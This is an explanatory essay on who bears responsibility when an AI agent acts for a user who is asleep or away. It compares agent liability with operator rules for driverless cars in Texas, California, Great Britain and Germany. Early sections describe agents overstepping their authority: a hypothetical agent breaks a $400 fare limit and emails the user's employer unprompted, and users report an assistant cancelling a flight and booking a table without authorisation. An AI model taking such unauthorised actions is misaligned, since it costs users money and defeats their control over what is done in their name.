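# Who is the responsible overseer when an AI agent acts for an absent user

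## What does it mean for an AI agent to act for an absent user?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as making purchases or sending messages, toward a goal someone has set. It works out the steps itself, whereas most earlier software waited for a person to command each one. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes a loop in which the model plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until it finishes the task or needs a person's input.

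That loop lets the user leave. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, describes a parent who asks an agent to book a flight home that lands before a daughter's recital, and to reschedule a dentist's appointment if it clashes. Such an agent can start work when an email arrives, rebook after a delay without new instructions, and continue a task for days. An absent user is someone who isn't watching while an agent acts for them, whether they are away, asleep or inattentive.

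It is unclear who is responsible for what an agent does while its user is absent. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of how agents fail, concludes that under current designs nobody can clearly attribute responsibility or enforce it. It asks whether responsibility should lie with the agent's owner, the user who triggered the act or the organisation that deployed the system.

### A flight rebooked overnight

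At 10 p.m. a user tells an agent to rebook a flight for under $400 and goes to sleep. During the night the agent buys a non-refundable ticket for $900 and emails the user's employer about the change. The user learns of both in the morning.

The purchase breaks an explicit limit, and a few lines of ordinary code could have checked the fare against it. The email breaks no instruction, because the user never mentioned the employer. Perhaps the new flight clashed with a meeting in the user's calendar and a courteous assistant would have told the employer, or perhaps the user had told the employer nothing about the trip.

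The case is invented, but users have reported similar ones. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) collects complaints about Instinct, an assistant that people reach by text message and connect to their credit cards, work accounts and password managers. One user wrote that he asked for a flight's cancellation terms and the assistant cancelled the flight. Another reported a $200 fee after it booked a restaurant table without his authorisation. Both accounts come from the users' own posts, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

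### What each party can see and stop

The user is one of several parties to the night's events. The provider is the company that runs the agent as a service, and the developer is the company that built the underlying AI model. One company can be both. The third parties here are the airline, the bank that issued the card, and the employer.

The user knows the limit but is asleep, so they exercised any control they have over the purchase before going to bed. In Anthropic's own apps, for example, a user can set each type of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". Products differ considerably in the control they offer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market, covers which actions need approval, whether the user can later revoke that approval, whether they can follow the agent live or only in a recording, and whether there is a stop control. Even an awake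 user would have only partial control. Cheong and colleagues point out that the model's weights, the provider's standing instructions, the tools and the safety filters all steer the agent, and that the user can neither observe nor change them.

The provider is better placed because it controls the harness, the instructions and guardrails under which the model operates. Anthropic gives the example of an expenses agent whose harness includes an instruction to flag any amount above $100, or never to submit a claim without the user's confirmation. A travel agent's harness could withhold the card whenever a fare exceeds the user's limit, without an employee of the provider having to monitor the booking. In an ordinary booking, the provider's software is also the only place where the $400 instruction and the $900 price are both available before payment.

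Developers have only a partial view of what agents built on their models do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls, the requests a model makes to use an outside service, from businesses that build on the company's models. Anthropic could examine each call but could not reliably link separate requests into one session of work, or tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place. It can follow a session from start to finish in Claude Code, its own coding agent. A developer's main influence comes earlier, in training, where it shapes how readily a model stops to ask. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues more broadly that the developer chose, maintains and may revise every feature of the system that a user meets.

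Airlines and banks can block the purchase without knowing whether the user would want them to. United Airlines' *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) announced on 11 November that the carrier was moving to shut unauthorised personal assistants out of its own platforms and out of bookings through travel agencies. Its reasons included unintended purchases and account changes. Two days later, PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that JPMorgan Chase blocks agents to which customers have given their card numbers. Agents already shop with cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. So whether the $900 purchase goes through might depend on the user's card and airline. Neither the bank nor the airline would normally see the $400 limit, and a block of this kind would also stop the purchase of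 a good $380 ticket.

The employer can stop nothing. It receives an email, and may not realise that software wrote it.

### Three kinds of absence

People schedule overnight tasks so that nobody has to stay up to supervise them, and it would be odd to call a sleeping user careless. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents by the role they leave to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An approver hears from the agent only when the agent fails, reaches a risky step or needs consent. An observer gets an activity log and an emergency off switch. An approver who is asleep can become an observer, because a request for consent sent at 2 a.m. gets no answer until morning. An agent booking seats must then either wait, and risk the cheaper ones selling out, or go ahead and leave the user to read about it in the log.

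A user who stays up and taps "approve" on every prompt while watching television is nominally in charge but isn't paying attention. Anthropic acknowledges that people sometimes tune out the repeated prompts when a task takes dozens of steps, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists "meaningless approvals" among the problems designers have yet to solve.

Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this share passed 40% by a user's 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a shift from checking each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The data cover only one company's coding product, however, and stepping in late suits work that can be undone, which makes it a poor fit for buying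 a non-refundable ticket. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of actions in its wider sample irreversible, but the flight purchase would count as one.

Other users cannot monitor the agent even if they want to. The Instinct customer who asked about cancellation terms was present throughout, but according to the account relayed by Direct Message News, the cancellation went through before the cost appeared. *Operational Agency* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, describes coding tools in which a single instruction launches a team of sub-agents that act without asking the user to confirm each step. They may take several consequential actions before any human notices. The paper argues that if the developer's design prevents the user from observing this conduct, the user's failure to intervene cannot count as a "superseding cause", a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability, because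 the developer could foresee that the user would not stop actions they could not see. This is a proposal, not settled law, though it is hard to see what the contrary rule would achieve, since even a diligent user could not comply with it.

A user can be absent in more than one way on the same night. If the flight agent hands payment to a sub-agent that the user cannot see, the user is away by design and could not have monitored the payment even if awake. Staying up would not have changed the outcome, which weakens any complaint that the user should have done so.

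### Three questions inside the word "responsible"

Someone who asks who is responsible for the $900 ticket may want to know whom the purchase binds, who pays for the harm, or who had a duty to watch. Even specialists use the word for several of these at once. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assigns the AI agent the "ultimate responsibility" for protecting the user from harm and resolving any problems with third parties, but assigns the user the "final responsibility" for having used the service. Both statements can be true only if "responsibility" means something different in each. An agent also has no assets, as Cheong and colleagues observe, so someone else must pay whatever it costs to resolve those problems.

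In the flight case the answers could come apart like this. These are plausible outcomes, and the law in a given place may differ.

| Question | The $900 ticket | The email to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the act bind? | The user, if the airline could reasonably take the booking for the user's own | Probably nobody, unless the email made a promise |
| Who pays for the harm? | The provider, for the $500 above the limit, if its software ignored the limit | The provider, if the user can show a loss and a fault in the design; otherwise the user lives with it |
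| Who had a duty to watch? | The provider, whose software held both the limit and the price | Perhaps nobody, since no one had set a rule about the employer |

Whether the purchase binds the user depends on contract law and agency law, the rules on when one person's acts count as another's. The principal is the person on whose behalf, and under whose control, an agent acts. A principal generally bears the consequences of what the agent does within its authority, including its mistakes. A $900 purchase on a $400 instruction falls outside what the user authorised, which is why the airline's reasonable belief matters so much in the table.

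Someone else may still bear the loss. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that responsibility fall on the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. The provider would answer for acts outside the agent's scope and for missing logs. The account holder would answer for fraudulent or malicious use and for knowingly overriding required warnings, none of which describes a user who set a limit and went to sleep. The platform on which the agent acts, here the airline's website, would answer for negligent authentication, and an independent certifier for grossly negligent review. Under this scheme the user has a good claim against the provider, but the airline can keep the $900 in the meantime, because a claim between user and provider does not undo the sale.

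Better records would not close that gap. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) reports that Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a technical standard for purchases by agents, records the information shown to each participant in case someone disputes the transaction. Such a record might prove that the instruction set a $400 limit and the checkout page showed $900, but somebody would still have to decide who bears the $500 difference.

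A duty to monitor the agent is also separate from liability for its mistakes. An employer can owe damages for an employee's mistake that no supervisor could have caught. Monitoring can also be poor without causing a loss. If the agent had found a ticket for $380, nobody would have lost anything, but the monitoring that night would have been just as poor.

### Why Level 4 cars are the nearest comparison

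The standard scale for driving automation, set by the engineering body SAE International, runs from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2, a human drives or supervises at every moment. A Level 1 feature handles steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature handles both. From Level 3 upward, the system performs the complete driving task while it is engaged, according to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 3, a human must still take over on request. A Level 4 system does all the driving within set conditions, such as a mapped city district, and reaches a safe stop without human help. A Level 5 system is not limited to set conditions.

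Agents also have a numbered scale, but its levels do not match the driving levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites the driving levels as evidence that such a scale can serve as a basis for regulation, then adopts the five user roles, from operator to observer, as its own L1 to L5. An L4 agent still asks its user to approve risky steps, while a Level 4 car needs nobody. The Level 4 car is therefore the closer match for an agent that works while its user sleeps.

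Lawmakers have also had to decide who counts as the driver of a car that drives itself. *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, early guidance to the American states from NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, explains that at Level 3 and below a licensed driver must drive, monitor the system or be immediately available to take over. At Levels 4 and 5 no licensed driver is necessary, at least under certain conditions. Traffic law is written for drivers, however, so legislators who wanted such cars on the road had to name an operator, the person or body the law treats as driving whether or not anyone is at the wheel. AI agents have no equivalent that is nearly as settled. The same guidance warned that identifying the operator "may not necessarily determine liability" for a crash, and it left the states to decide separately who must carry insurance.

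The comparison is limited because a car has a bounded task. It travels from one place to another on roads under conditions fixed in advance, and it can stop if it cannot continue. An agent's task is often open-ended because, according to Cheong and colleagues, the goal, rather than individual inputs, sets its boundary. Stopping may also be unsafe for an agent, for example if it has cancelled the old flight but not yet bought the new one. An agent's errors can also be harder to foresee. An automated car's designers could anticipate a driving error such as taking a passenger to the wrong airport, but few people who ask an agent for a cheaper flight would anticipate that it might email their employer.

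## Who is legally the operator of a Level 4 car that nobody is driving?

When a Level 4 car with an empty front seat breaks a traffic rule, whom the police hold responsible depends on local law. It may be the car's owner, the manufacturer of the driving system, a company that has registered for the purpose or, on paper at least, the driving system itself.

In the United States, each state decides who is legally the operator of a Level 4 car. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's table *Highly automated vehicles* (2026) lists fourteen states with no law or policy specific to these cars. Most of the other states let them run without a licensed driver.

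Naming an operator mostly settles who answers to the state for a broken traffic rule, but usually not who compensates an injured person. People confuse the two because both are called "liability". A car that runs a red light and hits nobody has broken a rule, but no one has a claim for damages. If neglected brakes fail and the car hits a cyclist, that may lead to a large claim even if the car was obeying every signal.

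### Owners, systems and volunteers

Under section 32-9B-4 of Alabama's code, which PocketLaw's *Automated Commercial Vehicles* (2019) reproduces, the owner of an automated commercial vehicle counts as its operator for traffic law. If a business leases or rents the vehicle, that business counts instead. A haulage firm that leases a driverless lorry therefore gets the ticket when the software changes lanes illegally. This is defensible even though the firm did not write the software, because the firm put the lorry on the road, an officer can quickly trace it from the number plate, and it can bargain with the developer over who finally bears the cost. The section covers only commercial vehicles and traffic law, so it does not settle whom an injured person should sue.

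Under the old *Tex. Transp. Code § 545.453*, the owner of the driving system, rather than the owner of the car, was the operator "solely" for assessing compliance with traffic law. *S.B. No. 2807*, in force since 1 September 2025, replaced that rule and made the engaged driving system itself the operator. Any citation goes to the vehicle's owner or, if the vehicle runs under a state authorisation for commercial service, to the company that holds the authorisation.

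The change makes little practical difference for a robotaxi fleet. Platform Aeronaut's *Texas registry*, a private tracker of state records, listed Waymo LLC as the authorisation holder for 736 vehicles on 1 September 2026. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, also developed the system that drives them. The change matters more to private owners. According to *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, a guide from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles, individually owned cars in personal use need no authorisation, so the citation goes to the owner. An owner who sends a Level 4 car to fetch a relative and then falls asleep would get the ticket if the software ran a red light. Under the old rule, that person could have argued that they owned the car but only licensed the software.

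The legislature also dropped the word "solely". The Texas Legislature's summary of the bill describes the system as the operator "including" for purposes of traffic compliance, so a lawyer could argue that it is also the operator for other purposes, such as a negligence claim. A court would have to decide, because the subchapter as rewritten by S.B. 2807 has no rule on civil liability. A separate Texas bill from 2025, which LegiPlex reproduces, would have made the system's manufacturer the operator for determining liability after a collision.

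Texas officials use the word "operator" inconsistently. TxDMV's *SB 2807 LE Handout*, a guide for police, defines the operator as "the entity or person who causes the Automated Driving System to engage". That definition is practical, since an officer at the roadside needs the name of a company, but it differs from the statute, which a court would follow. Florida's code, like the new Texas one, deems the engaged system the operator for determining compliance with traffic law.

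The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the states, took a different approach in its Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act of 2019. Under the act, a company declares itself to the state as an "automated driving provider" and designates the vehicles for which it will act as legal driver. It must show a real connection to the technology, such as having played a substantial part in developing the driving system. The provider might be a carmaker, a software developer or a fleet company. The state registers an automated vehicle only if a provider has designated it, so a manufacturer that wants to sell cars has a strong reason to become a provider or find one.

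This approach makes a company responsible for the car before it is driven, and the company must have accepted that duty in writing. Applied to the flight-booking agent, it would bar any agent from holding a payment card until a named company had registered as responsible for it. However, a provider can fail or withdraw, and a family that bought one of its cars would then own a vehicle without a legal driver. The Act also leaves injury claims to other law. It is a model law, so it has no force until a legislature enacts it, and Alabama, Texas and California each wrote their own rule instead.

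### What it means to call a machine the operator

A driving system owns nothing and cannot appear in court, so the Texas rule that treats it as the operator makes sense only as a way to apply traffic law to a car nobody is driving. If the code requires "the operator" to stop at a red light and the car has no operator, a defence lawyer can argue that nobody broke the law. Once the system counts as the operator, the car's conduct can be a violation even if no human did anything wrong. A separate subsection then directs the citation to someone who can receive it and pay the fine.

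Alabama uses a similar fiction for licences. Its code makes the owner the operator but deems the driving system to hold the licence, so a prosecutor cannot charge the owner with putting an unlicensed driver on the road. Texas has dropped the same fiction, and its current law requires no licence while the system is engaged.

Parking fines show that the absence of a driver matters little once the law has identified who pays. A parking ticket attaches to the vehicle, and its registered owner pays whether or not anyone knows who parked it. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8300 parking tickets* (2026) put Waymo's San Francisco fines at $957,008 from January 2025 to 17 July 2026, compared with $65,065 in all of 2024. A city could issue red-light tickets to robotaxi companies in the same way if state law allowed it.

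It is less clear whether that would change how the cars drive. Waymo's fleet grew over the same period, so the rising total doesn't show whether the fines restrained the company. A human driver who keeps running red lights also risks losing their licence. The nearest equivalent for a fleet is losing permission to operate, and states that allow driverless cars increasingly rely on that threat.

Texas has required companies to hold such permission for commercial driverless service since 28 May 2026. The Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend, revoke or restrict it if a vehicle is unsafe and endangers the public. The statute defines this as operation that has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. The department must first notify the company and give it a reasonable period to fix the problem. If the company does not certify that it has done so, the department issues a decision, which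 the company can contest before the department and then before a separate state hearings office. That office must hold the hearing within 60 days of the department's final determination, or the permission is automatically restored. By contrast, the department can suspend a company immediately for failing to update its documents.

According to its guide, the department is unlikely to act where the standard of serious bodily injury is not met. Running a red light without hitting anyone will probably lead only to a citation. Other incidents are harder to classify. DeGeurin (2026), in *What happens when driverless cars break the law?*, reports that as many as five Waymo cars in Austin blocked police and emergency crews on their way to a shooting, before the new regime became enforceable. If it happened today, the department would have to decide whether delaying an ambulance is "likely to result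 in" serious injury. Platform Aeronaut showed no closed complaints against Waymo on 1 September, but the regime was then three months old and the count excludes open complaints.

### California's notices of noncompliance

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket. They said on social media that their citation books "don't have a box for 'robot'". State law required officers to issue moving violations to drivers or operators, according to Rapid City Post's *California police pull over a self-driving Waymo for an illegal U-turn* (2025). California's Vehicle Code defined the operator of an autonomous car with nobody in the driver's seat as the person who caused the technology to engage, but this gave the officers nobody at the scene to ticket.

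The legislature had already passed Assembly Bill 1777 to fix this, and it took effect on 1 July 2026. Jonathan Groveman, a spokesperson for the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), described the rule in the Miami Herald as a response to "the gap in how moving violations are handled for autonomous vehicles". The rule creates a separate document for the company instead of broadening the meaning of "driver".

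California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains that an officer who observes an alleged violation may issue a notice to the manufacturer of the autonomous technology. The officer can tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming, then leave it where the car's registration papers are kept or give it to a company representative who comes to the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the notice goes to the address in the company's plan for dealing with first responders. The manufacturer then has 72 hours to send the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer asked for priority review because the driving appeared to put others in danger.

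*Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*, from KTVU, calls these notices tickets, but the car blog Wheelfront points out that they carry no fine. A notice is closer to a complaint on the company's file. The procedure is also unusual because it relies on the accused company to send the notice to its regulator, the DMV. To address that weakness, the DMV threatens the company's permit if it misses the deadline, so hiding a notice may lead to worse consequences for the company than the U-turn did.

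There is little public evidence yet of how often officers have used the notices. Even a full count would understate the problem, because an officer has to observe the violation. A California State Assembly hearing paper similarly concludes that the recorded incidents of robotaxis stopping and blocking traffic in San Francisco are probably a fraction of the total, since most reports come from late at night, when few people are on the street to notice.

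The DMV used a different process for the biggest sanction since July, which barred Waymo from running driverless cars on California freeways from 11 November 2026. Groveman told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), that the cars posed an imminent hazard because they kept entering active construction zones. Three had driven into a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get around a rolling traffic break by the California Highway Patrol. The DMV had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents on 18 May, six weeks before the first notice could have been issued.

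So the DMV could punish a company without the notices. It can use them to learn of violations it might otherwise never hear of, and a pattern of notices could support a later order against a permit. The freeway order also had a wider effect than any ticket could. Waymo responded by pausing freeway driving everywhere it offered it. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists these places as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the last three of which are outside California's authority.

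### No answer from Congress

Congress has not named an operator for driverless cars. The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act in 2017, but the Senate did not, and later versions have not become law. The main transportation bill of 2026 is the BUILD America 250 Act, which Representatives Sam Graves and Rick Larsen introduced in May. The National Association of Counties (NACo, 2026) describes it as a five-year, $580 billion programme for roads, bridges, transit and rail, with a range of policy changes. The bill was still in dispute in mid-November, when Wilson (2026), in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*, reported that the House Democrats' incoming leader on transportation had discouraged calls for a better one. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse.

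The executive branch is more active, but not on the question of who the operator is. The US Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* presents a roadmap for automated vehicles, which is policy rather than statute. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the administration was developing safety requirements for how these cars behave on the road. Such a rule might require every car to recognise a construction closure, but it would not determine whom a Texas officer should cite, because federal regulators traditionally govern the vehicle and leave drivers, traffic offences and insurance to the states.

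### Great Britain divides the driver's job between companies

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns most of a driver's tasks to regulated companies and leaves compensation to insurers, rather than naming a substitute driver.

A vehicle must be authorised before it goes on the road. JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain* explains that it must first pass what the Act calls the self-driving test, which requires that it can travel autonomously both safely and legally. "Legally" here means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so the regulator has to consider how often infractions happen, and running a single red light does not show that the car should never have been on the road.

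Every authorised vehicle must also have an authorised self-driving entity, which CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a law firm's guide, describes as a new legal body responsible for how the vehicle drives. This company, most likely the carmaker or the developer of the driving system, answers to the regulator. If the car later falls below the standard, the regulator can order the company to correct the problem, fine it, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

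Legal responsibility depends on whether the vehicle needs a human who can take over. Section 46 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines a "user-in-charge" as someone who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it while an authorised feature drives. Section 47 protects that person, with exceptions, from prosecution for offences that arise from the way the vehicle is driven, but they still have some duties.

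An empty robotaxi has no user-in-charge, so the Act adds a second company, the licensed no-user-in-charge operator. Carrilho's *UK Automated Vehicles Act* summarises its place in the scheme. This operator oversees the journey and deals with problems on the way, but it is not the legal driver. If the car's software misreads a signal and enters a junction on red, the self-driving entity is responsible. If the car then stalls across a tram line and nobody responds for an hour, the licensed operator has failed in its duty. One company may fill both roles. If the roles are split, the Act gives each company a duty that matches what it can control, and neither can escape responsibility by showing that the other was also at fault.

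In civil law, an accident victim does not need to work out which company failed. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the vehicle's insurer pays for injuries that an automated vehicle causes while driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. An encyclopedia entry on the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* attributes responsibility for such accidents to the manufacturer, but it omits that the insurer pays first and that the manufacturer may pay only if the insurer claims against it. CMS adds that the government can issue "redress notices" to the regulated companies if they breach a requirement and road users suffer loss, or even inconvenience or annoyance. These notices might cover the uninjured passengers on the blocked tram.

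Much of this is not yet law in practice. The official text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, current to 11 June 2026, still marks provisions as prospective, and the protection for users-in-charge carries that label. The parts now in force are at the edges of the scheme:

- On 1 January 2026, sections 55 and 56 extended existing offences about tampering with vehicles and fitting unsafe parts to cover software, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*.
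- On 15 May 2026 most of Part 5 followed, which provides permits for automated passenger services. Digital Policy Alert notes that the section on civil sanctions for breaching the permit scheme did not.
- On 7 January 2027, rules on marketing terms for automated vehicles take effect, as Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* reports.

A permit lets a company run a passenger service, but it does not bring the rest of the scheme into force. The government first aimed to implement the Act in 2026, but in 2025 it moved the date to late 2027. Until then, the British model is a detailed design that is untested in practice.

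### Germany keeps a human in reserve

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, in 2021 to allow driverless cars in approved operating areas. Unlike the British Act, the German Act requires a human "technical supervisor", which section 1d defines as a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle while it is running and approve manoeuvres for it. Section 1f makes the vehicle's *Halter*, or keeper, responsible for technical supervision. The keeper is the person or company that runs the vehicle on its own account, and is usually its owner. A company that owns a driverless shuttle must therefore appoint a person as technical supervisor.

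The supervisor approves or refuses manoeuvres that the shuttle proposes, but does not drive it remotely. If a delivery van is blocking the lane and the shuttle could pass only by crossing a solid line, the shuttle has to stop in a safe position, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough information to judge it. If the supervisor approves, the system does the steering. Between such requests the supervisor need not watch the road, so one person can look after several vehicles.

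Texas comes closer to the German approach than its statute first suggests. A company that wants to run driverless vehicles commercially must give the state a plan that tells firefighters and police how to reach a "fleet support specialist" whenever a vehicle is operating. Unlike the German supervisor, whose job is to supervise the car, the Texas specialist is there to help the emergency services.

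Civil liability in Germany depends little on the supervisor. Under section 7 of the same Act, the keeper is liable for injuries arising from the operation of a vehicle, regardless of fault, except in cases of force majeure. This rule long predates automated driving, but for vehicles in autonomous operation the legislature raised the limit for deaths and injuries to €10 million per event, twice the ordinary figure, and required the keeper's insurance to cover the technical supervisor too. An injured cyclist can therefore recover from the keeper's insurer even if neither the supervisor nor the manufacturer did anything wrong.

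### One red light under four laws

An empty robotaxi on its way to collect a passenger runs a red light and breaks the leg of a cyclist who had a green light. The same company runs the car and built its driving system.

| | Who answers for the red light | Who pays the cyclist | Who must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | The driving system is the operator, and the company gets the citation | The company or its insurer, if the cyclist proves negligence or a defect | The company, to the police and to federal regulators |
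| California | The company gets a notice of noncompliance and no fine | The company or its insurer, on similar proof | The company, which sends the notice to the DMV and files a crash report |
| Great Britain, once the Act is fully in force | The self-driving entity answers to the regulator | The vehicle's insurer, which can then pursue whoever was at fault | The regulated companies, under duties that regulations still have to fill in |
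| Germany | There is no driver to fine, and the keeper and supervisor answer only for breaches of their own duties | The keeper, through its insurer, without proof of fault | The keeper, which stores the crash data and gives them to the federal vehicle authority on request |

In Texas the ordinary duties after a collision, such as stopping and giving information, fall on "the automated motor vehicle", on a person acting for it, or on any human driver. The car can stop by itself, but with nobody aboard, the company's staff must in practice do the rest. A broken leg could count as serious bodily injury if the cyclist loses the use of it for a long time. The Department of Motor Vehicles could then also take action against the company's authorisation.

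A California officer who responds to the crash would probably mark the notice for priority review, which gives the company 24 hours to forward it. The company must report the crash separately. The California DMV aligns its crash reports with a standing order from the federal regulator NHTSA, and that order also applies in Texas.

For the cyclist, the American and European answers differ most over proof. In Texas and California, someone has to show that the company was careless or that the driving system was defective, and the company holds most of the evidence. The traffic violation may help, because American courts often treat a driver's breach of a traffic rule as evidence of negligence, and sometimes as enough to establish it. It is unsettled whether they will do so when software broke the rule and the defendant is a company that the statute does not call the operator. The absence of the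 word "solely" from the Texas statute could matter to an injured person on this point. In Great Britain and Germany, the insurer can pay before anyone has explained why the car failed to stop.

Required insurance also varies by state, which matters because a valid claim is worth little if the company cannot pay it. California requires at least $5 million of cover, according to IIHS. Texas starts with its requirements for ordinary cars, but S.B. 2807 also treats a driverless vehicle as a ride-hailing driver for insurance purposes, and those drivers must have much more cover once they have accepted a booking. The cyclist is therefore better protected if the empty car was on its way to a customer than if it was waiting for a booking.

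If the car belonged to a private owner who had sent it to collect a prescription and gone to bed, Texas would send the owner the citation, while California would send its notice to the manufacturer. In Great Britain, the owner could lawfully have sent the car out alone only if a licensed operator was overseeing the trip. In Germany, the owner would have needed to arrange a technical supervisor first, and would be liable to the cyclist despite being asleep.

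## What duties remain with the people in or behind an automated car?

An owner who sends a Level 4 car out and goes to bed no longer has to steer it, but must still keep its brakes in order. People remain legally responsible for replacing worn brake pads, buying insurance and tying down loads because driving software doesn't do these jobs. The duties fall to whoever owns or uses a private car, or to the company and its staff in a robotaxi fleet, where passengers have little to do beyond fastening a seat belt.

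### The driver's other duties

Great Britain has detailed rules for a user-in-charge, the person who sits where they could take control while the car drives itself. Under *Part 2 Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024) of the Automated Vehicles Act, this person counts as the driver under all other legislation, except where the Act protects them from blame for the driving itself. They will therefore keep a driver's ordinary duties once these provisions are in force. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 adds insurance consequences to some of these duties.

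- The user-in-charge commits an offence if the car is in a dangerous state, say with bald tyres or a loose roof load, and a competent and careful user would have found this obvious on engaging the self-driving feature.
- Whoever uses the car must have insurance for it.
- The insured person should install safety-critical software updates. If they skip one that they knew or should have known was safety-critical, and a crash results, the policy can exclude their own injuries and let the insurer reclaim from them what it paid to others.
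- Children under 14 must wear seat belts, and the user-in-charge answers for this as the driver.
- After a crash that injures someone, the user-in-charge must stop and give their details, or else report the crash to the police.
- Nobody should let the car start driving itself when that is inappropriate. A person whose negligence in doing so was the whole cause of a crash cannot claim from the insurer for their own injuries.

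A careful person can meet most of these duties before the car moves off, much as the user in the flight example set a $400 limit before going to sleep. The main exception is the duty to take over. *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024), a briefing from the British road-safety council PACTS, lists this duty with roadworthiness and maintenance as part of the user-in-charge's job.

### The British user-in-charge

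The user-in-charge is protected from prosecution for the way the car drives, including its use of signals and lights. This protection can continue after the automated part of the trip ends. For example, if the car enters a bend too fast, hands back control halfway round and then crosses the centre line, the person is still protected, provided they drove after the handover as well as could be expected of a careful and competent driver.

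The protection has exceptions even while the feature is on. A user-in-charge who gets out and leaves the car parked illegally can face the penalty, and they remain responsible for unpaid tolls even if the software chose the road. They also lose protection if they tamper with the equipment so that the car drives itself outside its authorised places and conditions. They keep it if the car drives itself there because of a fault in the feature, or if the regulator has withdrawn the car's authorisation and they could not reasonably have known.

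When the car needs a human to drive, it issues a "transition demand", which PACTS describes as a timed demand to assume control. The user-in-charge remains protected until that time runs out. After that, they are responsible for the driving like any other driver, even if they have not touched the wheel. Someone who sleeps through the demand could face prosecution if the car then rolls into a queue of traffic. An exception applies if the offence results from the car's breach of a particular safety requirement in its authorisation. The user need only produce enough evidence to raise that exception, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

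On the main point, however, the user has to prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the time had not run out. An honest user who was watching a film may have no evidence of either except the car's records, so the protection depends on their access to those records.

### What a German technical supervisor has to do

Germany's technical supervisor needs no general protection from blame for the driving, because they do not drive. Under section 1f of the Road Traffic Act, part of the text in Haufe's *§§ 1 - 6g*, they approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes if its data let them judge the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. They have three other tasks:

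- They switch off the autonomous function at once when the vehicle signals that this is necessary.
- They assess the signals that the equipment sends about its own condition, and take any safety measures those signals call for.
- They contact the passengers immediately when the vehicle has put itself into a safe stop, and arrange whatever is needed to protect traffic.

Each of the supervisor's tasks begins with something the vehicle does, so a supervisor who hears no alert has no duty to notice that a shuttle is drifting towards a kerb. They also don't have to approve a manoeuvre on poor information. If the video feed from a stopped shuttle is too dark to show whether a cyclist is passing, the supervisor can leave the shuttle where it is.

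A person could realistically respond to a vehicle's requests for help for a whole shift, but this works only if the vehicle can detect when it needs help. When the software misreads a scene with complete confidence, it sends no request, so the supervisor's skill makes no difference.

The law covers that risk partly through the keeper, who must have the autonomous systems maintained regularly and make sure someone follows the traffic rules that are not about driving. The industry association Bitkom thinks the details go too far. Its *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) objects to a full inspection every 90 days and a compulsory test drive in the pre-departure check, arguing that modern vehicles diagnose themselves continuously. That argument is reasonable for a faulty sensor, which the vehicle may well detect, but less convincing for a fault in the self-diagnosis,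 where an outside check is the obvious remedy.

Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, conclude that a private person who wants a vehicle only for their own use could hardly meet these duties, and that the legislature seems to have had commercial keepers in mind. Germany has made the supervisor's job manageable by giving the rest of the work to an organisation that can employ people to do it.

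### Drunk and sleeping occupants

A drunk user-in-charge commits an offence in Great Britain even if the car drives perfectly. The Act's protection does not cover the "condition or qualifications of the driver", so the usual alcohol limits and licence rules still apply. The sections on the user-in-charge do not forbid sleep, but a sleeping person is unlikely to respond to a transition demand.

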